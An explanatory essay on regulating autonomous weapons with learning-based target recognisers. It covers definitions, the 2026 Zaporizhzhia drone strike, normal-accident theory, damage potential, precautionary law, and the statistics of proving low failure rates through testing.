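# Regulating autonomous weapons when nobody knows how they will fail

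## What is regulated, and what it means for a rule to track uncertainty

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armies have owned such weapons for decades. Newer ones often contain a learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such a component can fail in ways that its designers, its testers and the soldiers using it did not foresee.

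Under most safety rules, engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and an official accepts or rejects the result. The official never considers a hazard that nobody listed. The alternative would be a rule under which how a commander may use a weapon depends on how much people still do not know about it. Whether anyone can write such a rule and make it work in an army is a question of engineering and statistics as much as law.

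### Weapons that select their own targets

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive classifies a weapon by whether the operator or the weapon chooses the specific target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has picked out an individual target, or one particular formation of tanks, and the weapon only tracks it and flies into it. A weapon is autonomous if the operator has named only a type of object, such as a model of tank, and the weapon finds the examples itself, even if a supervisor can watch and override it.

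Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, partly because armies often use weapons with less autonomy than they are capable of. The American firm Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, yet an operator reportedly approves or aborts each attack.

Diplomats at the United Nations have characterized autonomous weapons by what they can do. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from their expert group, covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), called the characterization in a later draft "workable and principled". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the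 group's chair stated for the record in September 2026 that a system's purpose and primary function make no difference to whether it is covered. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee.

Capacity is also the more useful criterion for thinking about failure. Requiring an operator to approve an attack gives a person a chance to catch an error in the drone's recognition software, but it doesn't change the error itself.

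One example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it detects a target, in this case a radar transmitter, and then dives into it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which relays the Red Cross's account, explains that such weapons use sensors to pick up characteristics such as heat, shape or movement and compare them with a predefined target profile. Harpy does this with radio emissions. A person specified what sort of signal counts as a radar, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

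On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. They believe its software then picked the final target on the approach, perhaps a propane tank, using its training to recognise such containers. The drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contact with an operator.

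The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its chosen target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Nearly all of this account comes from Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war, but Nvidia confirmed that the computers photographed in other recovered drones were its own.

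### What the learning component changes

Nvidia's small computers run applications that developers train on large amounts of data instead of programming explicitly, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*. To train a target recogniser, the part that labels objects in a camera image, engineers usually collect pictures and label them "propane tank" or "not a propane tank". An algorithm then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software's answers mostly agree with the labels. The trained software turns the pixels of a new picture into a score for each type of object, and the weapon acts on the score.

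The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage had no encryption, so investigators could examine the code that specified which classes of object the drone had learned to attack. That list of intended targets does not show which other objects the software would mistake for a propane tank, or in what light or from what angle. Nobody wrote down the conditions under which the recogniser errs, so even the manufacturer cannot look them up.

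Harpy can err too. A radar of the right type may stand beside a hospital, and programmers make mistakes that surprise them. But an engineer can work out much about which signals will trigger an attack from Harpy's target profile. With a trained recogniser, the engineer mostly has to test cases to find out, so the learning component worsens a prediction problem that weapons designers already had.

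### Failure modes and unintended engagements

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail to do what somebody intended. The Department of Defense counts any loss of intended function as a failure, along with any inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". When a system has a learning component, its design can differ from what was intended. Even with no broken part or coding error, a recogniser may respond exactly as its training shaped it to and still steer the weapon into the wrong object.

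An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The department's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures do not lead to an unintended engagement. For example, some of the drones Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate.

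The deaths of 6 July are harder to classify. Hitting the wall was plainly a failure. Whether the deaths were also an unintended engagement depends on what the Russian commander meant to hit and was prepared to accept, which cannot be determined from the wreckage. An engagement is unintended only if it departs from the intentions of the people using the weapon, so if a commander orders an attack on civilians and the weapon carries it out, the engagement was intended. Rules against unintended engagements therefore deal with loss of control and leave unlawful orders to the law of war.

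The department uses "minimizing failure" to mean reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while the mission still succeeds, since a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe but useless. That aim is reasonable, but it assumes that someone can say what level is acceptable.

### Three states of knowledge

People can sometimes estimate how often a weapon will fail. In an invented example, a test range fires 2,000 munitions from one production batch and 40 fail to explode. The type of failure is known, and its rate is about 2 percent as long as conditions in the field are like those on the range. An official can weigh that rate against the cost of a better fuze. This is risk in the strict sense, meaning a harm whose possible forms are known and whose probability people can estimate.

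The official is in a worse position when a failure is known but its rate is not. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. Both sides therefore know that the recogniser may miss a tank or detect one in the wrong place. How often this happens will depend on the sheeting, the weather, the approach angle and the training images. Measuring the rate would require flying the drone at sheeted tanks many times, and the result would no longer apply once the defenders changed the sheeting.

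Some failures are ones that nobody has thought of. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), an early paper on the problem from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that autonomous weapons may fail in ways that are both unanticipated and harmful, and that such accidents include a broader set of situations than international humanitarian law covers. Examples are hard to give, because a failure that someone can describe is no longer unanticipated, but one can imagine how such a failure might be discovered. After a strike on a campsite, investigators might find that a recogniser trained on propane tanks also responds to the rounded white end of a caravan under a low sun. This error, which had been on no hazard list, would then become a known failure with an unknown rate.

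Uncertainty, as distinct from risk, means not knowing how probable a failure is, or not knowing what kinds of failure are possible. The two need different remedies, because more trials of the same sort will improve the estimate for the sheeting but may never put a caravan in front of the camera.

A single weapon is usually in all three states at once. For example, its fuze may have a measured failure rate, while a weakness to decoys is only suspected and other ways it could fail are unknown. How much is unknown also depends on where the weapon is used, and is far less for a drone over open sea than for the same drone over a city.

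### Where rules act

States can write rules at four points in the life of a weapon.

- Rules on design and testing tell engineers what to build and what to try out; the American directive, for instance, requires tests that include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".
- Rules on approval to field determine who decides whether the forces may have the weapon at all, and on what evidence, including the weapon review, a state's legal examination of whether its forces can use a new weapon lawfully.
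- Orders for use set the operating envelope, the conditions of place, time, target and environment in which the weapon may act.
- Treaties bind states to one another, and in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, with its legal force left open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

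Some of these rules take much longer to make or change than others. An officer can change an operating envelope between two flights, but the parties to the convention talked for more than ten years before they agreed to start developing an instrument.

### Fixed rules and adaptive oversight

A fixed rule is a prohibition or limit that does not change with new evidence or an official's judgement. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans. That would be a fixed rule, because no test result, however good, would make those weapons permissible. The Red Cross also wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Somebody would have to use evidence and judgement to decide which weapons are unpredictable, so this rule would be less fixed than it looks.

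Under adaptive oversight, permission is provisional, and officials widen, narrow or withdraw it as evidence comes in. A recent Pentagon example concerns counter-drone equipment in general, not autonomous weapons as such. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, provides for interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Operators can then use a system while others complete the longer-term paperwork. The purpose of the memorandum is speed, and officials can use provisional permission to release a weapon early as readily as to hold one back.

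### The three tests

A rule tracks uncertainty if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Must officials establish how much is unknown about the weapon, and not only check it against listed hazards?
2. Does greater ignorance narrow what the weapon may do?
3. Does new evidence change the permission soon enough to matter?

These tests check whether a rule tracks uncertainty, not whether it is a good rule. A ban on every autonomous weapon would fail them because it would allow nothing, however much was known about the weapons, but it might still be the best policy.

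Officials have to ask about what is unknown separately from what has gone wrong. Suppose two target recognisers have never picked a wrong target in testing, but one has been through 20 trials on a single desert range and the other through 20,000 over towns, forest and snow. An official who looks only at recorded failures will treat them alike. The phrase "low risk" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it can describe a system that testers examined thoroughly and found few problems with, or one they hardly examined.

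A department could require a candid chapter on unknowns in every safety file and still approve the weapon on the same terms as before. To pass the second test, a rule has to tighten those terms: a smaller area, a shorter flight, no targets near people, an operator's approval for each attack, or no use at all until more is known. Some of the resistance to tighter terms is justified. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and a base that waits for a fully tested counter-drone system may be hit by a drone in the meantime. The harm from waiting is often easier to picture than a failure nobody has thought of, which is one reason to settle the terms before an emergency.

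Adaptive oversight can most easily become oversight in name only by acting too late. Someone has to collect evidence from the field, and someone with authority has to act on it before many more weapons are used. An October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them select targets. Still, if nobody monitors a system in the field, there will be no new evidence for deciding whether to change its permission.

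How soon a review must come depends on the weapon. The Molniyas came in waves, and the one that killed three people flew in a group of about six. If they all carry the same version of a recogniser, they share any errors in it, and an annual review would come many launches too late. A drone with no antenna that explodes on arrival also sends nothing back to the people who launched it, and in Zaporizhzhia the other side had the wreckage to learn from.

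## Why the failures of a learning weapon cannot all be listed in advance

After an accident, the cause usually looks foreseeable. If anyone had photographed caravans under a low sun, engineers would have known before the imagined recogniser flew that it could mistake a caravan for a propane tank. But the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some machines no list of possible failures will be long enough, however careful the engineers are. He had nuclear plants in mind, and only part of his argument applies to weapons with learning components.

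### Normal accidents

Perrow's argument concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling, in Perrow's definition as quoted by UNIDIR, means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but staff have time to correct a timetabling error. They also occur in a reactor, where the response cannot wait. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

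*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, follows Perrow's account of the standard example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal in the cooling system got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that showed the valve's position. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but left the core hot. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. Within 13 seconds of the start of the accident, that valve had stuck open and its indicator light had failed.

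The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators did not know which instruments were reliable. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. A third of the water in the core escaped. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

An engineer could have listed each of these faults beforehand, but a list of single faults would not have included the combination that caused the accident. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that could fail together and about 166 million sets of three, and the accident at Three Mile Island took at least five faults. Most combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out many of them by studying the design. But a design shows only the intended connections between parts, so it would not have shown that a leaking seal could affect the pumps.

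Adding safeguards does not necessarily solve the problem. UNIDIR warns that redundancy, meaning spare parts or duplicate systems that take over when something fails, can itself cause accidents. Each extra device can break or interact with the rest, and it makes the system harder to understand. The relief valve that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident was a safety device. People who feel protected may also take more risks. Aircraft have crashed with a correctly working autopilot because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

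This evidence better supports the claim that safeguards sometimes cause failures than the claim that they usually do. UNIDIR's example of redundancy is a skydiver's reserve parachute, which few skydivers would jump without, and the automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island did stop the chain reaction. A new safeguard removes some possible failures and adds others, so engineers need to re-examine the whole system after installing one.

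### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers noticed that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, run dangerous machinery with few accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared their view, high-reliability theory, with Perrow's in a table that UNIDIR reproduces. According to high-reliability theory, accidents can be prevented, but only under demanding conditions. Leaders must put safety first, and the organisation needs duplicate equipment and constant training. Its people must learn from their mistakes. Those on the spot need the authority to deal with surprises and a shared culture that leads them to respond in similar ways.

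The American submarine force is Scharre's best example. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, manufacture and testing. In the 40 years to 2003, when an admiral reported the results to Congress, the navy lost one more submarine, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

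Perrow's side objects to each condition. Safety competes with an organisation's other goals, people hide their mistakes, and nobody can train for an event that nobody has imagined. The demands on authority also conflict, because a complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs central control, since it leaves no time to recover if improvisation goes wrong. These objections explain why accidents never stop altogether, but SUBSAFE is good evidence that an organisation can make them far rarer, which matters a great deal to a regulator.

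An army may not be able to run autonomous weapons this way. Scharre thinks it "effectively impossible" to hold every military community in many countries to SUBSAFE's standard, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. UNIDIR notes that safety measures can conflict with the weapon's purpose. To preserve surprise, a commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator shut the weapon down. The commander may also not want the weapon to behave too predictably, because the enemy would learn to counter it.

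High-reliability organisations also depend on people noticing and reporting near misses, but a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia sends back no reports. A SUBSAFE inspector can examine a weld, but there is no comparable place to look for a flaw among the numbers inside a trained recogniser.

### From reactors to weapons

In Scharre's account, an operator controls an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. Complexity makes the system harder to predict. Once a weapon is out of contact, nobody can correct it before its flight ends. Having an operator approve each attack restores some opportunity for correction, because one wrong target then does not lead straight to the next.

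Even ordinary software can fail in ways that nobody predicts. On the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, all the onboard computers in eight planes shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed this fault, even though everybody knew where the line was. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. At that better rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA got its space shuttle code down to zero errors, but this took teams of engineers, and the program had only about 500,000 lines.

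Perrow's theory fits these cases better than it fits the caravan, where no chain of parts failed and one part gave the wrong answer for a scene. The learning component therefore needs a separate argument, based on the number of different inputs it may receive. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but nobody can list which of the rest a drone will encounter, or the right label for each, so engineers have to rely on a sample.

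Scharre describes a 2015 experiment that casts doubt on whether testers can choose the sample well by guessing where the software is likely to fail. The experiment used image recognisers that generally did about as well as people. They labelled pictures of what looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Scharre is troubled less by the errors themselves than by how alien they seem to people. An engineer who tries to predict a recogniser's mistakes will tend to think of ones a person would make, and so may miss errors like these.

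According to UNIDIR, in 2016 the techniques for finding out what a trained network had learned were crude, and nobody could formally prove how it would behave. Better mathematics would solve only part of this problem, because a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour. For a network that has to recognise propane tanks, that would require an exact definition of what a propane tank looks like, which no one has.

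The UNIDIR paper also repeats a possibly apocryphal story about a network that engineers trained to find tanks in photographs, but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Testing it on more photographs from the same days would not have exposed the mistake. That would have taken a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. A witness told the UK Parliament that such shifts can cause unpredictable outcomes, and that it was unclear whether any proven method exists for testing these systems.

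### Enemies and identical copies

A weapon operates among people who want it to fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Scharre regards this as the crucial difference between the two. An enemy can break into the weapon's software or send it false signals. An enemy can also study how the weapon reacts and turn those reactions against its owner, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

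An enemy who searches for a weapon's failures also undermines its measured failure rate, which is correct only when nobody is looking for patterns that fool the recogniser. Such a pattern might occur by chance in one scene in a million, but once an enemy has found it and started printing it on tarpaulins, it may appear in every scene that matters.

Opposing systems can also interact in ways that neither side intended or expected. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Investigators disagree about what started the fall, but automated trading at least made it worse. Rival traders do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody could have tested beforehand how the algorithms would interact. Rival armies cannot run such tests either, for the same reason. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too fast, but, as Scharre observes, war has no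 outside authority that can pause the fighting.

The other military difficulty is that a force buys many copies of the same weapon. Copies of one program will all make the same mistake if they meet the same conditions, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose an army flies 100 drones in a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking a wrong target. If the drones fail independently, the army should expect about one bad attack, and the chance that all 100 go wrong is 1 in 10^200. If they instead share a flaw that makes them all attack wrong targets in a certain kind of weather, and that weather has a 1 percent chance of occurring that day, the expected number of bad attacks is still one, but the chance of 100 is now 1 percent. A table of average failure rates would show no difference between the two fleets.

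Scharre's contrast with human soldiers is slightly overstated. Soldiers share training and habits too. Army investigators blamed a shared habit of trusting the machine for the way crews used the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Identical software also has an advantage, since engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy, but they need to find it before the conditions that trigger it occur.

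### Certain, or only possible?

Scharre writes that failures in complex systems may be unlikely but are "inevitable" over a long enough time. If each use of a weapon has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 63 percent after 10,000 uses and more than 99 percent after 50,000. If *p* is one in a billion, it is still only 0.005 percent after 50,000 uses.

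The chance of failure approaches certainty only if the weapon stays in use indefinitely and *p* does not keep shrinking. But militaries retire real weapons, and engineers repair them. If a weapon's chance of failure were 1 percent in its first year and engineers halved it every year after that, the chance of its ever failing could not exceed 2 percent, the sum of the yearly chances. The formula also applies to a fuze whose failure rate everybody knows, so it cannot show that a failure will be one that nobody foresaw.

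The argument that a learning weapon's failures cannot all be listed rests on the number of combinations and scenes that nobody has examined. This is a strong reason not to rule out unforeseen failures, but a much weaker reason to predict that they will happen. Three Mile Island is famous because it went wrong, and equally complicated plants that ran for 40 years without a serious accident do not become textbook examples. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a system with a clean record has not run for long enough.

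Scharre accepts that a complex weapon may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but he argues that nobody can confirm this for all conditions and that designers often cannot predict how often accidents will happen. The theory supports the claim that no one can honestly certify that a learning weapon has no failure modes beyond those listed. The theory does not show whether a particular weapon will have an unlisted failure before it leaves service.

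### Judging a weapon by the harm it could do

A rule that depends on an unreliable probability will be unreliable too. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. An official who multiplied probability by harm could have reached answers a thousand times apart, depending on whom he asked. Scharre thinks the engineers were probably nearer the truth, because a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost fewer than 100 missions later.

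Scharre proposes a measure that is easier to establish: damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it. This depends on the system's weapons, range and speed, where it operates, and how long a correction would take. An official can learn most of that from the design and the orders, without knowing what might fail.

To show how much it can vary, Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars and supposes that all carry the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets. One is the HARM, an American homing missile, and two are hypothetical drones.

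| Weapon | Time in the air | What the operator approves | Wrong attacks before anyone can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | about 4.5 minutes | a launch at a known or likely radar | at most one per missile |
| Harpy | more than 2.5 hours | a launch into a wide area | at most one per Harpy already flying |
| Drone that asks before firing | long enough to search a wide area | each target | usually one |
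| Drone that does not ask | perhaps 8 to 24 hours | the mission | as many as it has missiles |

Because copies of a weapon share the same faults, Scharre also wants armies to add up the damage that all the weapons of one type operating at once could do. Fifty drones with four missiles each could make 200 wrong attacks, but if only five operated at a time, they could make 20 before somebody could check the results.

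Two objections limit how far a rule could rely on this. First, counting attacks does not limit their consequences, since a single missile fired at the wrong ship during a crisis could start a war. Second, a weapon with a high damage potential may still kill fewer people on average than the soldiers it replaces. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In that case, a regulator who looked only at the worst case would reject a weapon that saves lives.

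The second objection is serious, but it depends on a trustworthy average, and nobody has one for a new learning weapon. Even when the average is the same, one reason to dislike large simultaneous failures is that an army can learn from one bad attack before it launches another, but not when 100 happen in an afternoon. Perrow advised weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and giving up some systems altogether.

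### Duties when nobody can foresee the harm

Lawyers face the same gap in knowledge. In *Autonomy and uncertainty*, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) divide it into three kinds of uncertainty: what autonomy means, when and how autonomous weapons will develop, and how their software will behave in unstructured, fast-changing surroundings.

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos think part of the legal debate should have started with the question of whether international law sets any standards for how states design, test, verify and authorise autonomous weapons. If people instead define such a weapon as a machine that can find and attack targets in accordance with the law of war, a lawyer can only answer that it is lawful if the engineers' claims are true.

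They look for an answer in international environmental law. They argue that states could already consider its principles when reviewing a weapon under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That article requires a state to check a new weapon against the Protocol and any other international law that binds the state, so a reviewer can look beyond the law of war.

In UNIDIR's summary, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos suggest a framework of technical standards, verification and evaluation procedures, risk assessment protocols, information and training for users, and "fail-safe" measures. Much of this can be done without predicting the particular harm. For example, a state can investigate a weapon and tell soldiers which conditions the testers never tried. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos also want an approach that "generates information" for managing the risk, so that less remains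 unknown over time.

UNIDIR doubts that states will build such a framework into weapon reviews, and thinks fail-safe measures "may prove to be a pipe dream". The procedures alone would also not make a state restrict a weapon it knew little about.

The precautionary principle, which also comes from environmental law, goes further. In its common form, a lack of proof that something is harmful is no excuse for delaying protection against it. UNIDIR says that for autonomous weapons this could mean a ban, or a moratorium until states agree on standards for preventing accidents and on how to verify that they are met. Anyone who wanted to introduce a weapon would have to show that it was safe. States might adopt a general criterion, like those in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, with lists they could update. In 2016, UNIDIR thought the prospects for this approach were poor.

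Shifting the burden of proof away from objectors helps a great deal with unforeseen failures. Otherwise, they have to name the failure they fear, which they cannot do if nobody has thought of it.

The principle gives much less guidance on what would count as a demonstration. No developer can show that a learning weapon is free of failures nobody has imagined, but neither can the maker of an ordinary missile, so a strict reading would forbid both weapons. The principle also does not settle cases where waiting is dangerous too, as it is for a base without counter-drone defences.

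A state could set the burden of proof according to how much damage a weapon might do, demanding much stronger evidence for a fleet that might make 200 wrong attacks over a city than for a single munition over open sea. It would then have to say how many trials without a failure are enough, and under what conditions the developer must run them.

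## What testing can prove about failures that have not been seen

The number of failure-free trials needed depends on the failure rate an official will accept. The calculation is short, but it assumes conditions that will often not hold for a learning weapon in a war.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

If a weapon has the same independent chance *p* of failing in every trial, it gets through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can then ask how high *p* would have to be for such a clean record to be a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with a 5 percent chance, so the tester solves

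(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This value is an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at 95 percent confidence.

If a weapon completes 100 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 percent. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that limit falls to 0.1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An army that flew 100 test missions a day would need more than eight years to complete them, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

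*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

A developer can get an unreliable weapon through a test by submitting many versions of it. Suppose an army requires 299 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits 14 versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 percent. An official therefore has to know about every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

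The trials must also be independent. A drone camera that takes ten pictures a second will produce 300,000 pictures in a flight of a little over eight hours, but they all show the same countryside in the same weather, so they count as far fewer than 300,000 independent trials. Flying 100 identical drones on one afternoon has the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between runs by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a run fails when the run before it has failed.

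Finally, the trials must be representative, meaning that each type of scene must appear in testing about as often as it will in use. Simulation makes it easier to run many trials. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulators, according to Zhao and colleagues. But engineers build a simulator from what they already know, so if nobody thought to include a caravan, even a billion simulated flights will not show how a recogniser responds to one.

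### Comparing weapons by their upper bounds

The invented records below show why an official should look at the bound and not at the observed rate.

| Trials | Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper bound (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 percent |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 percent |

A weapon with no failures in 100 trials could still be failing 3 percent of the time, while one with five failures in 10,000 trials is very unlikely to be failing much more than 0.1 percent of the time. A rule that ranks weapons by recorded failures would favor the first weapon and reward developers for testing very little. If the rule instead uses the upper bound on each weapon's failure rate, developers have to test more to get a better result.

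The new weapon, with 100 clean trials, may be the better of the two, but an official who relies on the bound will restrict it anyway because its record is short. The developer can correct this by running more trials, whereas an official who trusts a short record may discover the mistake when an attack goes wrong.

An army can also use the bound to limit how many missions it allows. If it is willing to risk one expected wrong attack over a campaign, it can divide one by the bound, which gives about 33 missions after 100 clean trials and about 1,000 after 3,000. Less testing therefore means fewer missions. But this limits only the average number of wrong attacks, and copies of a weapon that share a flaw may still all go wrong on the same day.

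### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation is the usual example of a field that needs extremely low failure rates. Its most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Two papers published in 1993 both concluded that testing could not show that software had reached such a level.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait was about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, it was 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

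They then examined two proposed shortcuts. The first is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, removing bugs one by one had cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. Based on the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

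The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So testers would have to run the voting system for as long as they would a single program to show that joint failures are rare enough.

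Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quantify the limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for some period, such as a thousand hours, without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50 percent.

They also used test data from a command and control system to show how quickly the returns from debugging diminish. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

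Nobody expects a drone to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armies accept more risk from faults in exchange for protection against the enemy. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable for a munition over open sea, an army can show that the munition meets it by running 3,000 trials without a failure.

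The same difficulty arises when the weapon is used in large numbers. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions a week and will tolerate no more than one expected wrong attack in a year. It needs a failure rate no higher than 1 in 52,000, and demonstrating that takes about 156,000 trials without a failure. If one wrong attack might start a war, the acceptable rate may be too low for any test programme to demonstrate.

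Some civil regulators have dealt with this by limiting what a developer may claim. British nuclear guidelines of the time, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it had to act, however well it was built. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protection. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

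### Adding what engineers already know

The calculations above assume no knowledge of how the weapon works, but engineers usually have some. They may have seen the design, checked parts of it, and worked on similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines such prior beliefs with test results. However, the statistician must state a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When the data contain few or no failures, the details the statistician made up can determine the result.

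Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In Zhao and colleagues' version for self-driving cars, the assessor states one main belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests and reports that confidence.

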